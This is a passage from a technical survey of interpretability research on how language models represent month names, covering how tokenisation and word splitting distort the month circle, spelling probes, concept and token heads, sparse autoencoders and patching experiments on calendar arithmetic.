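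The similarity between a word's vector and its sentence was a much less consistent guide, and even the direction of the correlation changed between models and layers. Temerko and colleagues also review earlier research on BERT, which found that a word's activations form clusters that match its senses.

Mean-centring removes a shift that moves every vector equally, as it does for the "-day" of the weekdays. The verb "may" affects only one month, so mean-centring would not remove its effect.

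### Why context cannot remove an ending

The experiment in Gemma 2 2B suggests that the representation of "May" is distorted when nothing earlier in the prompt identifies the word's meaning, and that a preceding phrase can greatly reduce the distortion. The model has enough information to place May among the other months, even though a bare prompt doesn't reveal this. Because the evidence comes from one model and one phrase, it doesn't establish how much context is necessary or which layers contribute most to the reduction.

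The same design says little about "-ber". A sentence can select the month and exclude the verb, but "September" has the same ending in every sentence. If the ending adds a vector $s$ to the representation $m(c)$ that the word would otherwise have in context $c$, comparing two contexts gives

$$\big(m(c)+s\big)-\big(m(c')+s\big)=m(c)-m(c').$$

The ending's contribution cancels in the subtraction, however large its effect on the month circle. A prompt about rhyme or spelling might make $s$ larger, and some of it would then remain after the subtraction. But "September" has its ending in every context, so a month circle that looks regular after "The month of the year is" could still contain the distortion from "-ber".

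## Experiments that keep the word and change its tokens

The opposite experiment keeps the word and its context fixed and changes only how the word is split into tokens. A tokeniser normally splits a given string in one way, but a researcher can bypass it and give the model the token IDs directly, once with the word as a single token and once with it in pieces. The meaning and the letters don't change, so any difference between the activations comes from the split. As in the comparison of contexts, subtracting the activations cancels whatever stays the same, so this design can't measure what information the model encodes about the letters of an intact token.

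Small changes to a text can also change how it is split into tokens. Llama 2's tokeniser splits "Hawaii" into two tokens but "hawaii" into four, according to *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024). A researcher who lowercases a list of names may therefore change their tokens unintentionally.

### How a model combines the pieces

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, split single-token words at random, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and checked whether the activation at the last piece came to resemble the whole word's stored vector. At layer 15 of 32 in Llama 2 7B, the closest stored vector was the original word's for more than 80 per cent of the split words. This was true in at least one layer for 93.2 per cent of them.

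Words with no single token need a different test, because the table contains no vector to compare with. Kaplan and colleagues inserted the activation from each word's last piece into a new prompt with an instruction to repeat a word twice. With activations from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the correct word in 64 per cent of cases. For 22.6 per cent of the words, no layer's activation produced the correct word. Kaplan and colleagues suggest these words may be missing from the model's "inner lexicon", the set of words it can recognise as units. The test itself could also have caused the failures, since the model does not normally receive such activations as input.

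Kaplan and colleagues describe two stages in how a model combines the pieces of a split word. In the first two or three layers, the last piece attends strongly to the piece before it, and this attention then falls by up to 90 per cent. Feed-forward networks then add updates that match the whole word. To test whether these updates matter, they split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the matching updates, which came from about 5 per cent of the layers. The share of words they could recover fell from 85 to 18 per cent, while removing the same number of random updates had little effect. Some of this drop is unsurprising, because they used the same method to select the updates and to measure recovery.

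In a more independent test, which measured behaviour, the model named the capitals of countries correctly 95 per cent of the time when the country's name was intact and 88 per cent when it was split. Removing random updates lowered accuracy on split names to 74 per cent, and removing updates that matched the country's name lowered it to 41 per cent.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* traces the process more precisely, using pairs of words with the same last piece, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or". In Llama 2 7B, the split form of "poor" has a second-to-last-layer activation similar to that of the intact word, but the split form of "error" does not. The experiment replaces one component's output at "or" in the "error" run with its output from the "poor" run. If that component carries information about the first piece, the final activation should move towards "poor".

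Replacing the attention output in layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) closed 53 per cent of the gap on average. Replacements at this position before layer 1 had no effect, because the position held only the vector for "or". As a control, the same replacement in ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat" closed only 6.2 per cent of the gap, compared with 50.8 per cent for split words on the same measure. Attention in this layer therefore matters much more for joining pieces of a word than for passing information between separate words.

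Pairs with the same first piece, such as "folder" and "food", isolate the second stage. Replacing the attention output had almost no effect on them, but replacing the feed-forward output in layer 1 closed 53 per cent of the gap. Scaling that output up from zero to its normal strength improved the match gradually. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* takes this as evidence against a discrete look-up of stored words. This conflicts only partly with Kaplan and colleagues, who also describe a "soft" lexicon that combines several vectors.

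The number of layers needed depends on the model and on how many pieces the word is split into. Gemma 2 2B closed 80 per cent of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words, layer 4 for three-piece words and layer 5 for four-piece words. GPT-2 XL reached the same point by layers 7, 14 and 17, respectively. Across twelve models, those that encode the relative distance between tokens generally closed the gap earlier than those that learn a separate vector for each position in the text.

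Splitting a word in a sensible-looking place can still fail to reproduce the intact word's activation. "Sh" + "own" gave almost the same final activation as "shown", with a cosine of 0.96, while "show" + "n" reached only 0.29. After "show" + "n", the most likely next token was "ights", as if "n" had begun the word "nights". Across all the split words, the fifth that best matched the intact words gave the same top prediction as them 78 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the worst fifth. All these words have a single-token form, so the results may not apply to rare words and names that are always split.

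### Words spelled out letter by letter

The most extreme way to split text is to make every character a token. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave three models multiple-choice questions split this way. At each character and layer, they listed the five vocabulary tokens whose stored vectors best matched the activation. A layer's recovery score is the percentage of distinct tokens from the normally tokenized question that appear in any of that layer's lists.

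| Model | Highest recovery score | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 95.7 to 96.8 | −3.5 to −7.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.1 to 55.4 | −2.3 to −9.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.9 to 71.2 | −30.8 to −35.8 |

Across four sets of questions, Gemma recovered most words in its early layers. Llama recovered about a quarter in its early layers and most of the rest in its middle and later layers. The score can count a word that appears in the wrong place, but a stricter version limited to the word's own characters gave slightly lower scores and the same pattern.

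Qwen had the lowest recovery scores but lost far less accuracy than Llama, so recovery alone does not explain how much accuracy a model keeps. Within the Gemma and Qwen families, though, models with stronger early recovery lost less accuracy, and larger models did better. On one set of questions, Gemma 2 2B lost 33.7 points and Gemma 2 9B only 3.5. Karkada and colleagues studied the month circle in the 2B model, so spelling out the months would be a severe test in that model.

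Yang and colleagues then blocked recovery in two ways. First, from a chosen layer onwards, they removed the part of the activations that pointed towards the recovered word, only at that word's characters. Accuracy fell sharply when they started in the early layers where words first became recoverable, but hardly changed when they started in late layers. In Llama, removing only the few words recovered early caused a large drop. The model apparently uses the recovered word soon after forming it.

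Second, they blocked attention between the characters of each word. Doing this in the first five layers reduced recovery in all three models. In one example, they spelled out "What is the capital of France?" and blocked attention only within "France". The probability of "Paris" fell from 0.9998 to 0.18, and the next most likely answers were two other capitals, "Rome" (0.17) and "Berlin" (0.12).

Longer tokens were generally harder to recover. In Qwen, the highest score fell from 0.86 for two-character tokens to 0.39 for those with five or more. This could matter for the months, because every name from September to February has at least seven letters and every name from March to August has six or fewer. An annual wave accounts for 77 per cent of the variance in name length, compared with 70 per cent for "-ber". If a model recovered long names less completely, the resulting error would look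 much like part of the month circle.

### Recovering "airport" from "air" and "port"

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, tested whether a split word can be identified from a representation at a later position. They chose 500 words that are single tokens in all five of their models (8 to 70 billion parameters) and split each into two pieces, such as "air" and "port".

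Their reference for each intact word came from J-lens, a method that estimates how a change in an activation affects the model's later output. It gives every vocabulary token a direction at each layer, and moving an activation in that direction favours the token. To derive a vector for a split word, Gong and colleagues put it in a fixed prompt that asks the model to remember a concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris. They took activations from the sentence about Paris, which comes after the split word and is the same for every word. The vector for word $C$ is

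$$v_C=\sum_t \alpha_t\big(h_t(C)-\mu_t\big),$$

where $h_t(C)$ is the activation at position $t$ and $\mu_t$ is the background at that position. Subtracting the background removes what the fixed sentence contributes, much as mean-centring removes what all months share. The weights $\alpha_t$ are never negative and add up to 1. Gong and colleagues set them using 300 other single-token words, for which they could compare the result with the J-lens direction.

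The original word was the closest of the 500 references for 98.0 to 99.8 per cent of the split words, depending on the model. The figure was 29.0 to 58.2 per cent using the vector for the first fragment alone, and 23.4 to 66.8 per cent using the mean of the two fragments' vectors.

These baselines fail because they use vectors for the fragments as separate tokens. The vector for "air" is the same whether the word is "airport" or "aircraft". Adding the vector for "port" brings in information about the second half, but also about other uses of "port", such as the drink. A mean also ignores order. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (Valois, Souza and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Gemma 2, where "ad" + "mit" makes "admit" and "mit" + "ad" makes the Spanish word "mitad", meaning half, so both words have the same mean. Valois and colleagues therefore represent a word as an ordered sequence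 of token vectors. The derived vector of Gong and colleagues avoids the problem because they read positions where the model has already processed both pieces in order.

The comparison leaves out the activation at the last token, so it doesn't show that reading from that token works worse. The derived vectors also had an advantage because their weights had been set to match the same kind of reference, though on different words.

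Retrieval is also an easier test than reproducing the shape of a concept family. On a perfect circle, a month could move almost 15° towards its neighbour and still be closest to its own reference. So all twelve months could pass the test even if the circle were visibly distorted.

### Where recovery is incomplete

Models also produce different token sequences for the same word. In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) put brackets around a sample of words in news articles and asked open models to replace only those words. In more than 11,000 trials, the models sometimes produced different token IDs that spelled the same word, which the researchers call "phantom edits". For example, the single token for "unbelievable" became "un" + "bel" + "ievable", and "February" with a leading space became "February" without one.

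Ayoobi and colleagues think the model treats the two sequences as different words, so that changing the tokens counts as a replacement. The outputs are only indirect evidence for this interpretation. A model might fail to replace a word and also happen to produce an unusual cut, especially since the experiment sampled outputs at random. The brackets could explain some of the cases involving spaces, because a word that directly follows a bracket has no space before it. Comparing the activations for the two sequences would be a more direct test.

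Splitting a word into several tokens can also affect its measured similarity to other words. Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024), in *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, compared pairs in which neither word, one word or both words were split. They used BERT and related older models, most of which read text in both directions. They averaged over ten sentences for each word and used WordNet, a database of word meanings, for reference similarities. Because split words tend to be rare, they also built a smaller set of pairs with similar word frequencies.

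Similarities were often less accurate for split words than for whole words, though the reverse was true for nouns with several meanings. Garí Soler and colleagues also found that two split words generally had a higher similarity than two whole words. A group of split names, such as the two-token US states, could therefore appear to cluster even if their meanings were no closer than those of the other names.

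### Choosing a position for a split month

Suppose a tokeniser splits "September", "October", "November" and "December" before the final "ber" and keeps the other eight months whole. A researcher who wants one vector for October can use the activation at the first token, the last token or a later position, or average the activations at the two tokens.

The first piece, "Octo", comes too early to identify the month, since its activation is the same in "October" and "Octopus". If the tokeniser also split "June" and "July" after "Ju", the activation at "Ju" would be identical for both months in every layer, given the same preceding text.

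The last piece has the opposite problem, because all four months start from the same stored vector at "ber". A simple model shows what happens as the pieces combine. Let $m_i$ be the vector for the intact month, on a circle of radius $r$, and let $b$ be the vector for "ber". The activation at the last piece is then

$$w_i=a\,m_i+(1-a)\,b,$$

where $a$ rises from 0 to 1 as the model assembles the word. For this example, let $b$ have length $r$ and be at right angles to the plane of the circle. August is intact, so its vector does not depend on $a$.

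| Degree of assembly $a$ | October to November | August to September |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $1.41r$ |
| 0.5 | $0.26r$ | $0.80r$ |
| 0.9 | $0.47r$ | $0.51r$ |
| 1 | $0.52r$ | $0.52r$ |

In the earliest layers, the four months form a single point far from the others, which a researcher could mistake for an unusually strong autumn cluster. By the time the word is 90 per cent assembled, the distances among the four months and between them and the others are nearly correct. Reading the last token is therefore much safer after the pieces have combined. Layer 3 is probably late enough for a two-piece month in Gemma 2 2B, but too early in GPT-2 XL. Even in later layers, a poor split such as "show" + "n" can prevent the activation from matching that of the intact word.

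Averaging the pieces keeps the incomplete activation at the first piece, as it would for "New York" and "New Jersey". If $p_i$ is that activation and the last piece is fully assembled, the difference between two split months is

$$\tfrac12(p_i-p_j)+\tfrac12(m_i-m_j).$$

This halves the calendar difference and adds a difference between fragments. Averaging would also put split and intact months on different scales.

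Measuring the activation at a later position, such as the final "was" in Tiblias and colleagues' date prompts, avoids the direct effect of "ber". But that activation also reflects the rest of the sentence and the model's prediction of the next word, and it may contain only as much information about the month as that prediction requires. Gong and colleagues' method reduces this problem by subtracting the background and setting the weights on known words.

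When a month also has a single-token form, the researcher can check the choice by running the intact and split versions in the same prompt. This gives two vectors for each month at every layer, and the distance between them should be small compared with the distance between neighbouring months. The check is not possible for a name with no single-token form, such as the Hausa "Oktoba" in Gemma 3.

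## Separating meaning from spelling inside a model

To measure what a model encodes about an intact token's letters, researchers need a method that splits a single activation into a part for meaning and a part for form.

### Reading letters from a stored vector

The simplest place to look for spelling is a token's stored vector, which is the same in every text. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, trained a small neural network, or probe, for each letter to predict from this vector whether a token contains that letter. Half the tokens in each test contained the letter, so guessing would be right about half the time. They also kept forms of the same word together when splitting the data, so that a probe could not be trained on "dog" and tested on "dogs". The probes performed at about chance on random vectors and much better on vectors from language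 models, with the best results from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

GPT-J's headline score was 93.7 out of 100, but Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, argue that this figure applies only to the letter "z". They measured 88 per cent accuracy across all letters. Part of that accuracy came from token length, because a long token is more likely to contain any given letter and the vectors carry some information about length. Accuracy fell to 84 per cent when they matched the lengths of tokens with and without the letter.

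For an ending such as "-ber", a probe for whole strings is more relevant. Kaushal and Mahowald trained a probe to predict from two tokens' vectors whether one token was part of the other, as "ome" is part of "some". It scored 86.6 with GPT-J's vectors and 70.0 with random ones. The random score is well above 50 because a probe can learn which strings, such as "en", are part of many tokens.

Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, set a harder task, in which a probe had to spell a whole token letter by letter from its vector alone. After training on 32,000 tokens, the probe correctly spelled 32.9 per cent of unseen tokens from GPT-2 Medium and none from random vectors. Some of this success came from similar training words. When Itzhak and Levy removed the 20 nearest neighbours of every test token from the training data, and then any word with the same dictionary form, the score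 fell to 16.5 per cent.

A single-token "September" could therefore share a component with "December" because of their spelling, even though a model never receives the letters. However, the four "-ber" months are less likely to show this effect because each has at least seven letters. In a small model that Sato and Sasano trained, the letter probe was right 80.4 per cent of the time for tokens of up to three letters and 62.3 per cent for tokens of seven or more.

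Later letters are also harder to recover from a token's stored vector than early ones. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) trained probes to identify each of the first five letters of a token in four models of about 7 billion parameters. In three of the models, the probes identified the first letter from the stored vector more than 80 per cent of the time, and accuracy declined with each later position. Yet when prompted to spell tokens out, Llama 3 8B got 94.4 per cent of them entirely right. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the model reconstructs most of the spelling in later layers, when the task requires it. A prompt such as "The month of the year is September" does not require the model to spell anything.

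They used a non-linear probe because a linear one failed. A linear probe could detect the vector $s$ that a shared ending adds in the simple model, but its failure here does not rule out that model. They counted letter positions from the start of the word, so a shared ending can fall at different positions. The "b" of "-ber" is the fifth letter of "October", the sixth of "November" and "December", and the seventh of "September". They also used only lowercase tokens, which excludes capitalised month names.

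### How the letters get there

A probe may predict a token's letters from its vector even if the model has not learned spelling itself. To separate the possible sources of this letter information, Sato and Sasano trained copies of a small GPT-type model on altered text. In one version, they replaced each token with its own fixed random string, so "she" might always appear as "wij". This preserves grammar and meaning but removes any link between them and the letters. In another, they replaced each letter at random every time it occurred. They ran both versions with ordinary subword tokens and with whole words as tokens. The table gives the letter probe's accuracy, where 50% is chance.

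| Training text | Subword tokens | Whole-word tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 66.7 | 61.2 |
| Fixed random string for each token | 53.8 | 50.0 |
| Letters replaced at random each time | 58.2 | 50.0 |

The whole-word model trained on ordinary English never received letters or word fragments, because each word was a single symbol, as in word2vec. The probe still reached 61.2 per cent. It can only have used regularities of English, such as the "y" in most adverbs, and its score fell to chance when the random strings removed those regularities. The whole-word model's score is about two thirds as far above chance as the subword model's, so much of what a spelling probe detects may be meaning or grammar that correlates with letters.

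Grammar helps predict "-ber", which has no function of its own in modern English, much less than it helps predict "-ly". When Kaushal and Mahowald gave their probes only information about parts of speech and types of name, "s" and "y" were among the easiest letters to predict and "b" was among the hardest. Ciaccio and colleagues (2025), cited by Sato and Sasano, found that models carry more information about prefixes, suffixes and stems than about meaningless strings.

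The bottom-left figure in the table is more surprising, because a text of random letters has no linguistic regularities. The information comes from the tokeniser, which merges letter pairs in a fixed order of priority. The letters at the edge of one token therefore affect which tokens can follow it, and the model learns these patterns. Sato and Sasano confirmed this with an artificial tokeniser: the probe reached 62.4 per cent, and dropped to 50.1 when they replaced the resulting tokens at random.

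This source is probably weak for a month that is nearly always a single token, since no other piece of the same word comes before or after it. The model would learn the month's spelling mainly from the occasional text in which the name is split. Kaushal and Mahowald tested the effect of such splits with static word vectors. Splitting 5 per cent of words in unusual ways during training raised the probe's score from 63.2 to 66.0, while splitting half of them lowered it to 62.3. They suggest that too much variation leaves the model with too few examples of each token.

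### Heads that copy meanings and heads that copy tokens

A probe starts from a property the researcher has chosen. Researchers can also look for parts of the model that already process meaning and form differently. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found such parts among attention heads that copy earlier text. Some copy the next token exactly, and others copy the meaning of a whole word.

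To find the second kind, they wrote a sequence of random tokens followed by a name of several tokens, then repeated the sequence, stopping just before the name. In a corrupted version, they replaced everything before the repetition, so the model could no longer look up the name. They then copied one head's output at the last random token in the intact text to the same place in the corrupted text, and measured how much the probability of the name's second token rose. A head that raises the probability of a token two steps ahead probably carries information about more than the next token. To find the first kind, they used random tokens instead of names and measured the effect on the next token.

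The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. When Llama 2 7B was about to copy "windowpane", which its tokeniser splits into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attended to "window" and concept heads to "ane". This fits the evidence that models combine the pieces of a split word at its last token.

Feucht and colleagues then disabled the highest-scoring heads of each kind by replacing their outputs with averages. Without the concept heads, Llama 2 7B became worse at translating words and giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Without the token heads, it could no longer copy nonsense, but the other tasks were unaffected. It could copy ordinary English words with either kind disabled, presumably because the other kind was enough. With 32 token heads disabled, the model paraphrased sentences it should have repeated, and Llama 3 8B rewrote a Python loop as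 an equivalent one-line expression.

Scores for the two kinds of copying were uncorrelated or negatively correlated across heads in all four models tested. However, each model had a few heads that ranked highly for both, and disabling token heads gave less clear results in Pythia 6.9B. The separation was also weaker for single-token words, which include most English month names.

### Analogies in Llama 2 7B

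Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the weights of these heads to transform activations. An attention head first decides which positions to attend to and then passes on part of the information found there. Two weight matrices determine what it passes on. In Llama 2 7B, $V_h$ reduces an activation from 4,096 numbers to 128, and $O_h$ converts the result back to 4,096. The product $O_hV_h$ therefore describes what head $h$ extracts from any activation, regardless of where it attends. Adding these products for the 80 best concept heads, a set $C$, gives a "concept lens":

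$$L_C = \sum_{h\in C} O_hV_h.$$

The 80 best token heads give a "token lens" $L_T$ in the same way.

They tested the lenses on analogies of the kind that made word2vec well known. For Athens, Greece, China and Beijing, they took the activation at the last token of each name after the phrase "She travelled to", multiplied it by the lens, and calculated

$$L_C\,w_{\text{Athens}} - L_C\,w_{\text{Greece}} + L_C\,w_{\text{China}}.$$

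The answer counted as correct if Beijing's transformed vector was the nearest among those for all the words in that set of analogies. Accuracy on analogies of this kind was 47 per cent with untransformed activations and 80 per cent with the concept lens. For capital cities, the concept lens was as accurate as the model's own answers after five worked examples.

The token lens was better where the spelling changes, as in coding − code + dance = dancing. Both lenses could turn a singular noun into a plural, which changes both its meaning and its spelling. Only the token lens worked for verb pairs such as "search" and "searches", where the ending mostly marks agreement with the subject.

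The best evidence that the two lenses select different information is that they help with different analogies. Each combines 80 heads of the same model, so if any sum of 80 heads cleaned up the activations, both should have helped with the same ones. Feucht and colleagues also tried summing all the model's heads, which did worse than the better of the two lenses on most of the word2vec tasks. The exceptions were the three tasks that turned adjectives into adverbs, comparatives or superlatives.

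These results do not show that meaning and spelling occupy separate subspaces. Each head's matrix has a rank of at most 128, so its output has at most 128 independent directions, but each lens combines 80 heads and covers all 4,096 dimensions. A lens therefore strengthens some directions and weakens others without removing any. Feucht and colleagues found that accuracy held up when they kept only the 256 strongest directions of each lens, so a much smaller space is enough for these tasks. But they did not measure how much the two smaller spaces overlap. If the spaces were unrelated, a vector from one would keep on average 256/4,096, or one sixteenth, of its squared length when projected onto the other. A much larger share would mean that the lenses use many of the same directions.

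The study's analogies included pairs such as May and June, in a mixed set about finding the next item in a sequence. It gives no separate result for months, and analogy arithmetic is a poor test of a circle. On a perfect month circle, the step from May to June points in a different direction from the step from September to October, so adding June − May to September gives a point whose nearest month is September, followed by August and then October. A better test would be to transform all twelve months with each lens and compare the Gram matrices.

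### Sparse autoencoders and words with two senses

Sparse autoencoders, which Engels and colleagues used to find the month circle, do not start from a division into two parts. They learn a large dictionary of directions $d_i$, called features, and approximate each activation $x$ as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i, \qquad f_i(x)\ge 0,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$. Training minimises

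$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes every feature in use, so most strengths become zero. Researchers hope each feature will then stand for one thing. If so, "May" might have one feature for the month and another for the verb.

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same sense in half of the pairs and different senses in the other half, such as outer "space" and the "space" between someone's teeth. An autoencoder passes on a pair if the word's strongest feature is the same in both sentences when the sense is the same, and different when the senses differ. The table shows the results for publicly available autoencoders. The second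 column of figures is calculated from the share of same-sense pairs that have the same strongest feature.

| Model | Different senses, different feature | Same sense, different feature | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 38% | 6% | 66% |
| Pythia 70M | 32% | 28% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30% | 26% | 52% |

In Gemma 2 2B, the model in which Karkada and colleagues studied "May", the strongest feature changed almost as often when the sense stayed the same as when it differed, so it was almost useless for telling senses apart. It was more useful in GPT-2 small, but most pairs with different senses still had the same strongest feature.

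The test may be part of the problem. An activation can have hundreds of active features (about 531 out of 24,576 in one of the autoencoders that Minegishi and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small). The strongest feature might represent the token regardless of its sense, and a weaker one might represent the sense.

For "ball" in the sense of a dance, Minegishi and colleagues listed tokens that the strongest feature makes more likely, including "oons", "oon", "istics" and "park". They connect "park" with the social event, but all four tokens continue the string "ball", giving "balloons", "balloon", "ballistics" and "ballpark". The feature seems to track the word's spelling more than the dance meaning. For "ball" in sport, by contrast, the list included "player", "players" and "handler". One example can't show how common such spelling-based features are.

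In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, different senses of a word were more likely to have different strongest features from about the sixth layer on. This is consistent with context gradually restoring "May" to the circle.

### Applying the tools to "May" and "-ber"

None of these studies reports a result for "May" as an ambiguous month or for the ending "-ber", but their methods would apply to both.

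For "May", a researcher could compare the active features in the prompts "The month of the year is May", "The name of the girl is May" and "May" alone. A feature that is active in all three but not at other months would track the token. A feature that is active in the first of these prompts but not the other two, and also at "April" and "October", would track the month. Subtracting the token feature's contribution $f_i(x)\,d_i$ should then bring "May" closer to the midpoint between April and June. The researcher would have to search all the active features, because looking at only the strongest one revealed little in Gemma 2 2B.

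The concept lens is less likely to help with "May" on its own, because it can select meaning that is already in an activation but can't supply missing context. In the analogies of Feucht and colleagues, accuracy for currencies was much lower without the phrase "You will have to pay in". They suggest that a word such as "real" is hard to recognise as a currency out of context. A bare "May" is similarly hard to recognise as a month.

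For "-ber", the lenses could be more useful. If spelling stretches the circle, the gap between August and September should be unusually wide after the token lens and closer to normal after the concept lens. A lens can also stretch a circle for unrelated reasons, so both should be compared with a baseline, the sum of all heads. In an autoencoder, a spelling feature would be active on the four "-ber" months and on "timber", "number" and "member", but not on "autumn". A feature active on the four months and "autumn" would represent the season.

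### When a method imposes its own categories

All these methods may create the split they are designed to find, especially in a small family such as the months. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a linear probe can separate almost any of the 495 possible groups of four months from the other eight. Perfect separation of the "-ber" months is therefore not evidence of a real split if the researcher trained the probe on those same months.

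Using such a probe to remove spelling would be worse. Suppose a model's months form a perfect circle of radius $r$ and spelling has no effect on them. A researcher estimates the ending's direction by subtracting the average of the other eight months from the average of the four "-ber" months. The result is a vector of length $1.25r$ that lies in the plane of the circle and points towards late October. Removing that direction from every month to eliminate spelling would instead delete one of the circle's two dimensions, leaving the months on a line with January on top of February and November on top of April.

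Training on other words avoids this. A probe could learn "-ber" from "timber", "number" and similar words and then rank the twelve months. A random order would put the four "-ber" months first 1 time in 495. But a probe that had accidentally learned seasonal information would also rank neighbouring months together. There are only 12 runs of four consecutive months, so the fairer figure is 1 in 12, which is too weak to show that the probe had learned the ending. The Polish months in "-eń" would give a stronger test because they are not all consecutive.

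The published studies use several such controls. Testing a spelling probe on random vectors measures how much it can achieve by itself, and testing it on Sato and Sasano's whole-word model measures how much it can infer from meaning and grammar. For autoencoders, Minegishi and colleagues calculated that if features were active at random, nearly every pair would have different strongest features. This would look like perfect separation of senses if only different-sense pairs were tested, but accuracy falls to 50 per cent when same-sense pairs are included. They also found that an autoencoder trained without the penalty on active features had lower accuracy, precision and recall than the sparse one. A further check would be to train an autoencoder on a model with random weights, since any features it found there could not reflect learned concepts.

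Feucht and colleagues selected the heads used in the lenses by how they copy names and random tokens, before anyone used them for analogies, so the selection could not have been fitted to the analogy results. Disabling the heads also changed what the models could do, which would be unexplained if the division existed only in the researchers' method. Those experiments covered copying, translation, synonyms and antonyms, but did not test whether the same heads carry information about the order of the months.

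## Interventions that test whether the model uses the structure

A model can have a month circle without using it, as GPT-2's failure at calendar arithmetic suggests. Probes can't show whether a model uses a structure, because they can read a property from activations even if nothing later in the model depends on it. To test this, researchers change the structure and see how the output changes. If they move an activation from January's position to April's and the model then answers as if the question had named April, later layers must be reading the month from whatever the researchers moved.

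The usual technique is patching, which replaces part of an activation with the same part from another prompt. Patching the whole activation at "April" into a question about January transfers the month's meaning, its spelling and everything else in the vector, so a changed answer doesn't show which of these mattered. Separating their effects requires a more selective intervention.

### Moving a month around the circle

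Engels and colleagues intervened on questions such as "Four months from January is". They reduced the activations at the month's token to five principal components. They then fitted a linear map $P$ from these components to the month's ideal position on a circle, $c(\alpha) = (\cos 30^\circ\alpha,\ \sin 30^\circ\alpha)$ for month number $\alpha$. To change the month to $\alpha'$, they replaced the activation with

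$$x^* = \bar{x} + W^\top P^+\big(c(\alpha') - PW\bar{x}\big),$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation over all the questions, $W$ contains the five components and $P^+$ converts a position on the circle back into an activation.

The new activation combines the target month's ideal position on the circle with the average value in every other direction, and none of it is copied from a real question about that month. If "May" is normally displaced at right angles to the circle's plane, the intervention removes that displacement, along with any spelling information outside the plane. If the model still gives the expected answer, it can do this task without the displacement or that spelling information.

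In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this intervention had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the target. It usually worked better than replacing only the five components. The evidence was clearest for weekdays, even though Mistral answered only 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama only 29. The effect dropped off around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day or month to the end of the prompt. When Engels and colleagues tried positions inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the model's answer depended mainly on the angle of the position.

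A map fitted to the correct positions might pick out a plane that has little to do with the circle Engels and colleagues had found without supervision. They therefore repeated the weekday intervention in the plane from their sparse autoencoder. At layer 8 of Mistral, the target answer's score exceeded the original answer's by 2.01 on average, which corresponds to about 7.5 times the probability. The fitted plane gave a lead of 2.58. At layer 6, the autoencoder's plane gave a lead of 2.32, while the plane fitted at layer 8 had no effect.

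The interventions by Engels and colleagues show that later layers can read the day or month from the circle at that word's token. The paper concludes that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks, but the interventions don't show whether the model, after reading the day or month, finds the answer by rotating around the circle.

### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild*, published by Feucht and colleagues in May 2026, examined how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than going six steps around the circle of months.

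Feucht and colleagues first located the addition. They trained a method to find small subspaces that change the answer in a predicted way when their contents are patched from one question into another. For example, patching only the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce "December". At the last token of the prompt, just before the feed-forward network in layer 18, patching worked in 93.4 per cent of test cases for the starting month and 97.5 per cent for the number of months. Immediately after that network, patching the starting month mostly stopped working, but patching the answer succeeded in 85.2 per cent of cases. The network therefore appears to combine the two inputs. Probes couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer at this position until layers 22 to 25.

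They then patched between month questions and plain sums, in both directions:

- **From a sum to a month question.** Patching from "6+8=" into any month question should make the model answer "February". It gave the predicted month about as often as it answers ordinary month questions correctly. The model did not output the number itself.
- **From a month question to a sum.** Patching from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum should make the model output 14. It gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in more than 60 per cent of cases. The patch never raised the probability of a month name.

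This is a strong test of independence from token form because it transfers a quantity between prompts that write it differently. "August" and "8" share no letters or tokens. The prompt "6+8=" contains no month name, so a vector copied from it can't produce "February" by carrying over the spelling of a month name.

Patching also shows that the copied vector carries the sum and not only the word the model is about to produce. Two months after January and three months after December are both March, but the sums are 3 and 15. Patching from these questions into addition prompts gave different numbers. If the vector had represented only the word "March", the numbers should have been the same. When the model answered a month question incorrectly, as with twenty months after October, patching still produced the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases. The model can therefore add correctly but fail to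 convert the sum into a month.

A search that optimises for a particular answer might find a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Feucht and colleagues reduced this risk by training the subspaces for months and for addition separately. The training included no patches from one format to the other, so the search could not have fitted the results of those patches.

They also identified 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in layer 18's feed-forward network, that do most of the addition. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on plain sums from 94.6 to 24.1 per cent, and on month questions with intervals of up to a year from 81.3 to 36.8 per cent. The neurons respond in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers but not a twelve-month year.

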